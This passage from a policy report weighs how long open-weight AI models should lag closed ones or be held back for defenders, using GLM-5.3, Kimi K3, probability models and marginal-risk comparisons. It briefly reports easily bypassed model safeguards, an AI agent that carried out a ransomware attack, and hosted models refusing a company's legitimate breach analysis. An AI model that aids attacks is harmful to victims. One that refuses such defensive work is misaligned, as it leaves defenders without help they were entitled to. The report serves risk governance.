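Brooks accepts that open models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw, but he doesn't think this is enough reason to hold them back. He thinks governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when they are confident in the evidence that a model poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. He cites the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which found that experts disagreed widely about loss of control and that it was still unclear whether AI favored cyber attackers or defenders.

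He also argues that a model's developer is only one of many parties that can prevent harm. Banks can block suspicious payments, for example, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. If those defences work, losing the developer's own safeguards matters less.

Brooks argues mainly that a permanent gap would do harm. Businesses would depend on a few companies for technology they could neither inspect nor adapt, which he calls "digital feudalism". Open models let users check for hidden faults, keep sensitive data on their own machines and retrain a model for local needs. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. Instead of an enforced gap, he would accept outside evaluations before release, with the findings shared with bodies such as CAISI and AISI, and a documented decision to publish.

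Brooks said in 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That claim is difficult to maintain for cybersecurity after the Firefox result, which involved an open-weight model. Restrictions in that field can now meet his demand for specific evidence of harm, though it doesn't follow that a lag is the right restriction, or that other fields need one.

Another reply is that the other defenders in Brooks's argument may exist but react too late. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the critic Papadatos argues that the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities because a hospital can't adapt in a week the way a ransomware gang can. The article also gives an example that supports Brooks. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's systems breached its network.

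How much a lag would hurt users depends on how many of them need the very best model. Brooks's argument is strongest if useful applications require frontier capability. But Microsoft (2026) and other supporters of open weights, in a joint letter to policymakers, praise them partly because organisations can use efficient models for ordinary work and save frontier ones for "genuine frontier problems". Open models that are a few months old are also cheap. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with the comparable Claude models. For most users, then, a lag of several months would probably do much less harm than losing open models altogether. Researchers who study the newest capabilities would lose more from the lag.

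### Above, at and well below the frontier

Tse and colleagues use distance from the closed frontier to decide how carefully to examine a model, without setting a minimum lag. They divide open releases into three bands:

| Position relative to closed models | What they recommend |
|---|---|
| Above the frontier | The most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards |
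| At the frontier | Standardised tests and shared safety guidance |
| Well below the frontier | Simplified tests, with self-governance by developers and the open-model community |

They reason that a model adds little risk if people can already get the same capability cheaply elsewhere. The bands also avoid some of the downside that worries Brooks, since even a model above the frontier can be published if it passes. A developer still has to place the model in a green, yellow or red zone before release, and a red model stays unpublished however far behind the frontier it is.

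The bands have no numerical boundaries. GLM-5.2 could belong in the middle band because it matched the best closed models of four months earlier on short hacking tasks. It could also belong in the lowest band because CAISI judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. The two bands involve quite different amounts of testing.

A model's band can also change even if the model stays the same. If a closed developer makes a large advance the week before an open release, the open model may drop from "at" to "well below" the frontier and qualify for simpler tests, although it is as dangerous as before. Those tests might not reveal that it belongs in the red zone. Developers could prevent this by keeping a fixed set of tests for any model with potentially dangerous skills and using the bands only to add tests for leading models.

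Monitoring in the top band can only be indirect. Tse and colleagues suggest looking for modified versions on public websites, or inferring likely abuse from what happens on hosted models. Most of the protection for a model above the frontier therefore has to come before release.

### The American cap that Lambert expected

In July 2026, a much stricter limit from the US government seemed possible. Lambert (2026) predicted in *6 months to live for open models* that the most likely action was a ban or indefinite delay for open-weight models meaningfully above the level of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. He expected an open model to pass that level within six months.

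Lambert, who opposed such a ban, based this forecast on unofficial reports of White House discussions about a new executive order, and said there was no official information. He thought the order itself would probably affect only Chinese models and government use, but feared it would lead to wider restrictions.

A lag rule raises the limit automatically as the closed frontier advances, but the cap Lambert described would have stayed fixed until the government raised it. If closed models started at the cap and the length of tasks they could complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, after a year they could complete tasks nearly six times as long as models at the cap could. Lambert expected the government to raise the threshold over time, but far more slowly for open models than for closed ones. The starting level was also vague, because CAISI rated one of his reference models, GLM-5.2, below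 another, Opus 4.8, in cybersecurity.

He argued that an American ban would fail if other countries allowed the same weights, because criminals could still download them while law-abiding Americans would lose access. He thought only a global agreement could limit open models, and that the world was far from one. The same objection applies to a lag rule that only one country enforces.

The White House took nearly the opposite approach. On August 4, officials presented leading AI companies with a framework for voluntarily submitting certain models for government testing before release. In *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026), Ramkumar reported for the *Wall Street Journal* that the framework covered only closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking capabilities. Guancha's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, added that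 Chinese open-weight models would also be exempt.

Under this framework, the government can test a closed model while exempting an equally capable open one, even though only the closed model can be withdrawn after release. The exemption makes more sense if officials expect open models to stay behind, because the government will usually have already tested a closed model with similar abilities. It is harder to defend if an open model catches up or takes the lead. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that exempt open-weight models might still face review if they make a breakthrough in capability, but gives no threshold for one.

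The administration had still not published the framework in October. One of the unanswered questions listed in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) is which models the framework covers.

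## How long should defenders have a model before its weights are published?

A lag compares a new open model with older closed ones. A developer can also leave a margin by delaying the release of a single model's weights. It first hosts the model and lets selected defenders use it to find and fix weaknesses. It then publishes the weights on a set date or when the defenders have reached an agreed point. The model's capabilities stay the same during this defender-first window, so the margin is only one of time.

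Security researchers who find a software flaw already tell the maintainers privately and withhold the details until the maintainers have had time to write a fix. Daniel Commey notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a defender-first window has the same structure. But publishing weights is riskier than publishing a report, because a report exposes one flaw, while weights may help people find thousands.

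### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed that no Chinese lab had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying an open release.

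Defenders did not have exclusive access to the model during those two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that at launch anyone could use it through Z.ai's API or a subscription costing from $18 a month. Z.ai reserved only sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners and added safeguards to reject malicious requests, according to eWeek. Tse and colleagues say the partners got access before the API opened. Both accounts can be true if the partners began before August 14. Neither gives a starting date, so the partners' head start may have been longer than two weeks.

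ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names some of the organisations that tried the model on real software, including Tsinghua and Nankai universities and the security companies Qi An Xin and Venustech. It does not identify them as the partners in the access programme.

Z.ai said it used the extra two weeks for a comprehensive safety evaluation, but its *GLM-5.3* model card contains no results from that evaluation. Outsiders can't tell what the evaluators tried or what finding would have stopped the release.

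Z.ai had also fixed the date in advance. It announced that it would publish the weights two weeks after launch, and it did so on August 28. According to Ifeng's *GLM-5.3* report, the company attributed the extra evaluation to the model's advanced cybersecurity capability, but that doesn't explain why the wait was two weeks. Tse and colleagues write that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its evaluations, so the work may have happened to fit the schedule. If the evaluators had needed five weeks, Z.ai would have had to break a public promise.

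Other documents offer few numbers to compare with this one. Tse and colleagues recommend staged release for models in their yellow zone but don't say how long any stage should last. According to Aspen Digital, a US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which companies share certain models with the government up to 30 days before release. Officials would use that time to review risks rather than to repair software.

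Z.ai's restrictions ended when it published the weights, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use their most capable models for exploiting flaws. The GLM-5.3 licence requires a security review only from companies that have more than $10 billion in annual revenue and want to offer the model as a service. The extra fortnight did not produce durable safeguards either. Abdullahi reported in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (2026) that Anthropic later found the model's safeguards easy to bypass.

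Z.ai also published a related model, GLM-5.3 Flash, during the window. Flash has 320 billion parameters, compared with the larger model's 753 billion. If it shares much of the larger model's hacking skill, some attackers did not have to wait until August 28.

### What became of the vulnerabilities

Alongside the model, Z.ai opened a public register of security flaws that its GLM models had helped to find. On August 18, according to the article *GLM-5.3* by the IT company noze, the register listed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects, including 1,097 rated critical or high. Z.ai had disclosed 53 of the findings, about 2%, and kept the other 2,383 under embargo.

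One company, Clouditera Security, had submitted 56% of the findings in the register, and laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai had submitted another 22%. noze reads the totals as the output of a coordinated disclosure programme, not of a single model. The totals therefore do not measure what defenders achieved with GLM-5.3 during its two-week window.

They also do not show how many flaws had been fixed. Maintainers may have fixed some of the embargoed ones, since an embargo only keeps the details private. But the August count does not show what happened to most of the 2,383 before the weights came out ten days later. Once the weights are public, an embargo offers limited protection, because an attacker can run the same model on the same projects and may find the same flaws.

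Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by May 22 it had reported about 530 critical or high-severity flaws to maintainers. They had patched 75, according to Aspen Digital, and several had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not design fixes fast enough. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities and knew of patches for 629.

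The patched share fell from about 14% to 12%, even though the number of patches rose more than eightfold. The two counts may not cover the same severities, and the later one includes flaws that maintainers had only just heard about, so 12% is not a final success rate. Still, the later count came nearly seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave it to selected defenders.

Defenders are limited mainly by how many people they have. Someone has to confirm that each finding is real, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and get users to install it. noze cites a study from the CyberGym benchmark team in which manual checks of 759 crashes confirmed nine new vulnerabilities. With a more capable model, the number of candidates grows faster than the number of people available to check them.

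### Kimi K3's eleven days

Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed a similar schedule. The company announced the model and opened hosted access on July 16, 2026, then published the weights on July 27. In Commey's account, nobody received the model before the public did, so the staged release gave defenders no head start over attackers.

People also may not be able to use the weights as soon as they are published. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. A small hospital could not do that on July 27, and neither could most criminals, unless someone with the hardware sold them access. Commey suggests recording four dates for every release: when the model is announced, when hosted access starts, when the weights are published, and when each group can actually use the model. The fourth date matters most for a defender-first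 window and is the hardest to observe.

### The chance that defenders finish in time

Commey models a developer that already has a dangerous model and can choose among four policies. It can keep the model under controlled access, give it to selected defenders before publishing it, publish it at once with default safeguards, or publish it at once with minimal restrictions.

Under the second policy, defenders receive the model at time zero but are no safer until they finish deploying the protection they build with it. Meanwhile, a sophisticated adversary might try to steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary, or use a comparable model from another developer. The window gives defenders a head start only if they finish before the adversary succeeds in one of these ways and before the developer publishes the weights.

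Defenders finish at rate *μ* and the adversary finds a substitute at rate *λ*, both per year. Defenders who need one month on average have *μ* = 12. Commey assumes exponential waiting times, so the chance of finishing tomorrow is the same however long the work has already taken. The window lasts *τ* years.

The probability density for defenders finishing at time *t* is *μ*e^(−*μt*). The chance that the adversary still has no substitute at that time is e^(−*λt*). Multiplying the two and adding up over every moment from 0 to *τ* gives the chance of a real head start:

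∫₀^*τ* *μ*e^(−*μt*) e^(−*λt*) d*t* = *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

The first factor is the chance that defenders would finish before the adversary if the developer never published the weights. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

Commey uses an illustrative value of 0.95 for *λ*, so the adversary needs a little over a year on average. With *μ* = 12 and a window of two weeks, the formula gives 0.927 × (1 − e^(−0.497)), or about 36%. The table also covers longer windows and slower defenders.

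| Window | One month on average (*μ* = 12) | Half finish within 43 days (*μ* ≈ 5.9) | 4.8 months on average (*μ* = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 36% | 20% | 9% |
| Three months | 89% | 71% | 42% |
| Six months | 93% | 83% | 60% |
| Weights never published | 93% | 86% | 72% |

All three values of *μ* are illustrative assumptions. The first is a round number, and the last is Commey's baseline, which is also invented. The middle one uses a real figure from Aspen Digital, 43 days (up from 32), which is the median time to fully resolve a flaw on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. That is probably too fast for this purpose, because someone has already found and confirmed those flaws.

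With a two-week window, the adversary's speed hardly matters, because defenders fail mainly when the developer publishes before they are ready. If the adversary could never find a substitute, the chance in the first column would rise only from 36% to 37%. The adversary's speed matters more with a long window, since extra time can never raise the chance above *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*). Extending the window from three months to six adds less than four percentage points in the first column, so by then a developer would do better to help defenders work faster.

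A developer can also use the formula to work out how long a window it needs for an 80% chance. It needs about 56 days for the fastest defenders in the table and 141 days for the middle group. No window is long enough for the slowest group, because their chance never exceeds 72%.

These figures overstate how well short windows work, because exponential waiting times imply that many defenders finish very early. That is unlikely when every patch has to be written and tested. If every defender took exactly one month, a two-week window would protect nobody, while a three-month window would work about 92% of the time.

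The formula also describes a single representative defender and leaves out leaks from the selected group, fixes that don't work, and the share of exposed systems the group looks after. If the group looks after half of those systems, an 89% chance of finishing in time means that, on average, only about 45% of all exposed systems would be protected before publication.

Commey calculates a best window of 1.72 years under the baseline assumptions. But the model capped the window at two years, and Commey warns against treating a result so close to that limit as a recommendation. The advantage over publishing immediately with safeguards was also small. Developers could use the model to size a window once they have measured *μ* and *λ*, but nobody has measured either yet.

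### Dates or milestones

Since nobody knows *μ* in advance, a developer could wait until defenders have finished their repairs. Commey proposes tying the window to milestones such as tested patches, protected systems and coverage of the open-source components that other software relies on. The window would then automatically shorten or lengthen with the pace of the repairs.

If a developer promises to publish the weights once maintainers have patched 80% of known flaws, the percentage can fall even as they patch more, because defenders keep finding new flaws with the model. Anthropic's maintainers fixed more than 500 additional vulnerabilities between May and November, yet the percentage patched fell. A developer could avoid this by freezing the list of flaws on a particular day and counting only those.

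A patch also protects nobody until users install it. The Firefox exploits described earlier, from Ament, Edelman and Barry's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026), depended on the delay before installation. A developer that released the weights as soon as maintainers published their fixes would give attackers the model just when they could use those fixes to find the vulnerabilities. The milestone should therefore be based on installed updates, or include a waiting period after the last important patch.

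Defenders may also never reach a milestone. A volunteer maintainer may never respond, and selected companies may delay because they benefit from exclusive access. Commey observes that without records of what defenders deploy, nobody can tell whether their privileged access led to any protection. Commey also suggests support for organisations that could not ship fixes on their own, which would address the problem of unresponsive maintainers but not that of companies that delay.

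A practical scheme would probably need both kinds of limit. For example, a developer could freeze a list of 500 serious flaws after the first month, wait until users had installed fixes for 90% of them, and hold a review after nine months if that had not happened. The developer would have to decide beforehand whether to publish anyway or keep the weights private if the target was missed. Commey's list of events that should reopen a release decision includes failure to deploy promised protections. It also includes new weights from abroad and a large fall in the cost of running models, both of which could make further waiting less useful.

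Delaying publication disadvantages defenders outside the selected group. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 breach of its network, it had more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions to analyse. Commercial hosted models refused the work because the records contained real attack commands, so the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. If the weights had still been in a defender-first window, Hugging Face could not have used them unless Z.ai had already selected it. A developer can reduce this disadvantage by admitting new defenders quickly in an emergency.

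### AI-assisted attacks before the release

Attackers were using AI agents before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. In July 2026, the security company Sysdig reported what may be the first documented ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish, according to Aspen Digital. Partway through, the agent rewrote its exploit code in 31 seconds. In August, researchers at Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, Axios reports.

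Both cases came to light before August 28, so a longer window for GLM-5.3 would not have prevented them. Aspen Digital cites a dashboard on which the average time from a flaw's public disclosure to its use in an attack is less than a day. A window therefore does little good if users install the fixes weeks after disclosure.

### Why patching time is a poor guide for biology

A defender-first window suits software because the same model can find a flaw and help repair it, and maintainers can send the repair to millions of machines at almost no cost. It suits biology much less well, because a model that works out how to make a pathogen more dangerous does not also produce a vaccine, and a vaccine would still need trials, factories and people willing to take it.

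The nearest equivalent to a patch may be DNA screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check orders for dangerous sequences. Tse and colleagues cite mandatory screening as an example of a measure that makes society more resilient. A company could update its screening software quickly. But a customer refused by one company can try another, so the protection depends on nearly all companies taking part, which may require new laws in several countries.

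Suppose such defences take two years on average, so that *μ* is 0.5, and *λ* stays at 0.95. A two-week window then succeeds about 2% of the time and a six-month window about 18%. Even if the developer never published, defenders would finish first only 34% of the time. These inputs are invented, but the results will be similar for any defence that takes years to build.

Sharing the findings is also riskier. A security researcher can tell one maintainer about one flaw, and the danger largely disappears when users install the fix. A list of workable biological threats stays dangerous until defences exist, and each additional person who sees it could leak it. Vaccine developers and screening companies can use a hosted model under supervision, so their work does not depend on the weights eventually being published. The developer of a model with serious biological capabilities would therefore have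 better grounds for withholding the weights until particular defences exist, even if they never do, than for choosing a number of weeks.

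## Should the limit rise when similar weights are already public?

A developer thinking of withholding a dangerous model may find that another company has already published a similar one. Under the marginal-risk rule, the developer compares its planned release with what people can already download, and publishes if the release would add little risk. The limit for weights then depends on what other developers have published as well as on how dangerous the model is.

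The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes marginal risk as important for keeping restrictions proportionate to the danger. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains that marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk. The probability of a catastrophe is hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, but a developer can compare two models by giving them the same tests.

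### A limit that other developers can move

Let *P* be the test score of the most capable published weights and *ε* the most a new release may add to that score. The limit for weights is then *P* + *ε*. If the deployment limit is *L*, the limit for weights is *L* − *P* − *ε* below it.

Suppose a developer hosts models that score up to 70% and releases weights that score up to three points above the best public weights. If the best public weights score 50%, it can release weights that score up to 53%, which is 17 points below its hosting limit. If another company then publishes weights that score 62%, the release limit rises to 65% and the margin shrinks to five points. If someone publishes weights that score 70%, the release limit rises to 73%, and the developer could release weights that it considers too dangerous to host.

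Nobody can withdraw published weights, so *P* never falls, and the marginal-risk rule gets looser as public models become more dangerous. In transport, comparisons with existing systems usually have the opposite effect. Williams and colleagues describe a European principle that requires a new system to be at least as safe as the current state of the art, so the standard gets stricter as transport gets safer.

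Two models with equal scores may also be poor substitutes for each other. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that a model that can find software flaws may be unable to carry out an intrusion. Hardware matters too, since Kimi K3 needs more than the single accelerator that gpt-oss-120b runs on. A new model with Kimi K3's hacking skill and gpt-oss-120b's hardware needs would not raise *P*, but it would help many attackers who can't run Kimi K3.

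Williams and colleagues list three conditions for misuse risk to stay the same when a company loosens its safeguards to match a competitor's. Attackers must know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the last condition unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths.

They also doubt that companies can judge their competitors' models accurately. This is less of a problem with open weights, because a developer can download a rival's model and fine-tune it just as it would its own.

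### What a release adds when people can find substitutes

Commey calculates how much a release adds for each group of users. Each group has its own substitution rate *λ*, like the adversary's in the defender-first model, so under restriction the chance that it has found a substitute by time *t* is 1 − e^(−*λt*). A release raises that chance to 1, so the increase is e^(−*λt*). If the model is worth *q* units of capability to the group, the release adds

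*q* × e^(−*λt*).

Commey's baseline assumes that sophisticated adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95, with *q* equal to 1.10, and that defenders find them at a rate of 0.70, with *q* equal to 0.95. After one year, the release has added about 0.43 for the adversaries (1.10 × e^(−0.95)) and about 0.47 for the defenders (0.95 × e^(−0.70)).

Opportunistic attackers would misuse a model that was easy to get but are poorly equipped to find a substitute, so their substitution rate is close to zero. Commey gives no *q* for them, so the table uses 1.

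| Group | Chance of a substitute within a year | Added after 3 months | Added after 1 year | Added after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Defenders | 50% | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Opportunistic attackers | About 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With these inputs, the release helps sophisticated adversaries more than defenders during the first seven months, and helps defenders more after that. A developer could therefore reach either conclusion, depending on the time horizon it chooses.

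Opportunistic attackers gain the most, though they may do less harm with each unit of capability. Suppose a unit prevents as much harm when defenders have it as it causes when sophisticated adversaries have it. After a year, defenders' gain exceeds sophisticated adversaries' gain by only about 0.05, so the release does net harm if opportunistic attackers do more than about 5% as much damage per unit as sophisticated adversaries. This calculation doesn't account for the fact that the weights can't be withdrawn.

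The marginal-risk rule instead assumes that everyone can already download and run an equivalent model. All three groups then have a very high *λ*, and the release adds almost nothing for any of them. The rule is much weaker if only well-resourced groups can use the existing model.

### When release overtakes restriction

Commey also works out how quickly adversaries must find substitutes before broad release becomes better than restriction. The simplest version of the model discounts future harm at a rate *ρ* of 0.35 a year. Suppose sophisticated adversaries would do 100 units of harm, after discounting, if they had the model from the first day. Withholding it prevents only the harm they would have done before finding a substitute, which is

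100 × *ρ*/(*λ* + *ρ*).

At the baseline rate of 0.95, withholding prevents about 27 units of harm. Let *N* be the net value of release's other effects: the benefits to users and defenders, minus the harm from opportunistic misuse and irreversibility. Release is better when *N* is larger than the harm that withholding prevents, that is, when *λ* is above *ρ*(100/*N* − 1).

| Other net benefits of release (*N*) | Release is better if adversaries find a substitute, on average, in less than |
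|---|---|
| 50 | 2.9 years |
| 20 | 8.6 months |
| 10 | 3.8 months |
| 0 or less | Never |

If opportunistic misuse outweighs the benefits, *N* is negative and restriction is better no matter how quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. A developer therefore can't justify a release just by showing that a hostile government already has something similar.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Commey ran a fuller version of the model with 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Releasing the weights at once with default safeguards was best in 43.6% of the combinations, a defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. The share for controlled access fell to 7.7% with a narrower range of inputs and rose to 32.3% with a wider one. These percentages are shares of the input combinations tested, not probabilities.

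Opportunistic misuse affected the choice more than adversaries' speed did. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest. Its share fell from 25.3% in the quarter with the slowest adversaries to 12.9% in the quarter with the fastest.

The lag between open and closed models can't be used to estimate the missing substitution rates, because it measures the time between releases rather than the time a particular group needs to obtain a working substitute.

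### How small steps add up

The main objection to the rule is that many small increases can add up to a large one. In the earlier example of the five-stage cyberattack, suppose public weights start at 50% and each new release adds three percentage points. The first release raises expected harm from $31 million to $42 million a year. After ten releases that each follow the rule, public weights score 80% and expected harm is $328 million a year, more than ten times the starting figure.

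The steps also become more harmful. The first three points add about $11 million a year and the last three about $57 million.

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, and the Frontier Model Forum calls it "risk creep". Williams and colleagues add that standards could collapse quickly, because a single careless developer can raise the baseline for everyone.

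In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI for comparing gpt-oss with existing models, which they call a "moving target". They note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. The criticism is stronger against a developer that relies on the comparison without a second test like OpenAI's High threshold.

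### Three ways to stop the drift

A developer could compare every release with what was available on one fixed date. In the example, it would measure each model against the original 50%, so the first release would pass at 53% and the second would fail at 56%. The developer could allow an increase of more than three points over that baseline, but other companies' releases would no longer raise the limit.

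Two companies use fixed dates in their capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) assesses how much a model helps novices create known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Neither company uses its date to set a separate limit for publishing weights.

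*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers do not consistently specify which kind of baseline they use, and it recommends that they do. Without that information, readers can't tell whether "little added risk" is relative to a search engine or to last month's most dangerous model.

Regulators or developers could let each release add three points but cap the total increase at 12 points over two years. Public weights that start at 50% would reach the cap at 62% after four releases. Someone would have to track the total across companies, and developers might rush to publish before others used up the allowance.

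No developer or researcher discussed here has proposed a numerical cap. The closest proposal is Tse and colleagues' recommendation to review thresholds periodically. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends preparing to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable, which also requires someone to track it.

A developer could set an absolute limit, allowing small additions only while public weights remain below a fixed level. With a limit of 65%, the first five releases in the example would pass and the sixth would fail. The *International AI Safety Report* proposes that companies or regulators first set a stable threshold for tolerable risk and then assess marginal risk against it, but it does not give a number. OpenAI's two tests for gpt-oss are a practical example of this approach.

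An absolute limit is probably the best of these fixes for a single developer, because the developer can apply it without agreeing with others on a shared allowance. For models below the limit, the developer could still use the marginal comparison to help decide how thoroughly to test.

### When a public model is already above the limit

An absolute limit is hardest to defend once someone else has crossed it. If public weights score 75%, a developer that withholds a model scoring 72% may protect very little. Lambert's objection to a ban in only one country applies here too. In AI Frontiers, Brooks objects to repeated proposals in the US Congress to license only low-risk frontier models for open release. He says they would criminalise uploading other open models, and even downloading them.

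Commey considers a hostile state that already has a substitute for the model. Withholding the model does not reduce that state's capability, but it may leave defenders with worse tools. Restriction is then worthwhile only if the opportunistic misuse and lasting harm it prevents outweigh what defenders and other users lose.

This argument is strongest when the adversary has an equivalent model and defenders don't, perhaps because the adversary stole it or because defenders can't legally use a foreign one. If both sides can already download an equivalent model, withholding another provides little protection, but users also lose little. They would lose things such as better support for their language, lower running costs or a more suitable licence. Those losses may still justify a release, but the developer should count them separately from any loss of capability, since users already have that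 capability.

The case for raising the limit to match a public model is weaker for harms that don't depend on an attacker choosing the best tool. Williams and colleagues note that accidents, such as a model giving dangerous health advice, increase with the number of people using risky models. In another of their examples, a model has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, and a second such model could roughly double the risk even though it is no more capable than the first.

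### What company frameworks allow

By October 2025, at least six companies had safety frameworks that explicitly or implicitly took competitors' models into account, according to Williams and colleagues. Some do this when they measure risk. Microsoft, for example, considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models. Others let a competitor's release change the protections they require.

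OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions for relaxing safeguards after a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI confirmed in its 2026 governance framework that it was still using the *Preparedness Framework*, but has since begun rewriting it.

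The last condition would be hard to meet with an open-weight release. If users can strip the safeguards from both models, OpenAI's model is no more protective than the other. It might qualify if OpenAI had filtered dangerous material from the training data, since that protection is harder to undo. The clause therefore gives OpenAI more room to relax a hosted model's safeguards than to publish weights.

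Anthropic made a broader change in February 2026. It had previously committed to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It now argues that if one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. The version of July 2026 allows Anthropic to proceed partly on marginal-risk grounds when industry-wide risk is high, but it must publish:

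- how its models and protections compare with competitors', and how the comparison affected its decision
- the benefits of continuing
- what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the total risk. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI prefers this honesty to commitments that a company won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

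Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework addresses publishing weights more directly. It allows the company to lower its recommended security level if a model is not meaningfully different from public models with weaker security, or if the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. The first condition is a marginal-risk test, but the second could permit a release that adds considerable risk if the company expects large enough benefits.

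None of these companies gives a number for *ε*. OpenAI rules out a "meaningful" increase in overall risk, and Anthropic's 2025 policy referred to a "small" one. Two developers could follow the same wording and allow very different releases, and each developer's releases would become part of the other developer's baseline.

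## Can the margin be calculated from expected harm?

Words such as "small" and "meaningful" leave developers free to choose almost any limit. A developer could instead decide how much harm is acceptable, estimate how much a model would cause under each form of release, and derive both limits from the acceptable amount. The margin would then be the difference between the two limits.

Anterola and colleagues come closest to calculating the margin from expected harm. They estimated how much cybercrime a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add each year under five forms of release. They aimed to make companies' safety thresholds comparable and don't propose a separate limit for open weights, but their figures imply one.

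### From global cybercrime to one model

Anterola and colleagues start their estimate with the annual cost of cybercrime without AI. They use Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti's figure of $500 billion, which has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this cost among ten kinds of attack, from mass phishing by unskilled criminals to attacks on national infrastructure by governments. For each kind, they estimate how many extra attempts AI would make possible and apply the harm equation from the opening section.

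For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and $4 million of harm per success. AI adds 10% more attempts, and these succeed 60% of the time, the rate at which Mythos Preview completed the simulated network attack. The added harm is

5,000 attempts × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year.

Phishing for passwords does less harm per success but is far more common. AI adds 16 million attempts, 12% of them succeed, and each success costs $10,000, which comes to $19.2 billion. Across all ten kinds of attack, the total is $67.9 billion a year if the model is on a public API. About 73% of that comes from high-volume crime such as phishing and email fraud.

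Anterola and colleagues then apply an exposure multiplier, which compares the harm under each form of release with the harm under a public API. The multiplier can differ between attackers. Vetting keeps out most unskilled criminals, for example, but a government can pose as a legitimate customer.

They compare the results with $1 billion, a figure from laws in California and New York that define catastrophic risk. The last column shows how much the harm would have to fall to reach that figure.

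| Form of release | Multiplier | Added harm per year | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2.00 | $135.8 billion | 99.3% |
| Public API | 1.00 | $67.9 billion | 98.5% |
| API with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion | 97.5% |
| Access for vetted users | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion | None |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | None |

California's law applies the $1 billion figure to a single incident, whereas the table adds up a year of attacks, most of them small. Anterola and colleagues therefore use the figure only as an order-of-magnitude benchmark and don't suggest that any one attack would reach the legal threshold.

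### The margin depends on the hosted product

According to these multipliers, open weights are twice as exposed as a public API, 3.3 to 4.4 times as exposed as a filtered API, and 22 to 2,000 times as exposed as vetted access, depending on the attacker. The same model can therefore need a small margin relative to a public API and a very large one relative to vetted access.

Heron, the hypothetical model from the opening section, shows what these ratios mean in test scores. Its simulated attack has five stages, so expected harm rises with the fifth power of the success rate per stage. Let *L* be the deployment ceiling and *r* the number of times more exposed open weights are than the hosted form. The two forms cause equal harm when the limit for weights is

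*L* ÷ *r*^(1/5).

With a ceiling of 70%, the limits are:

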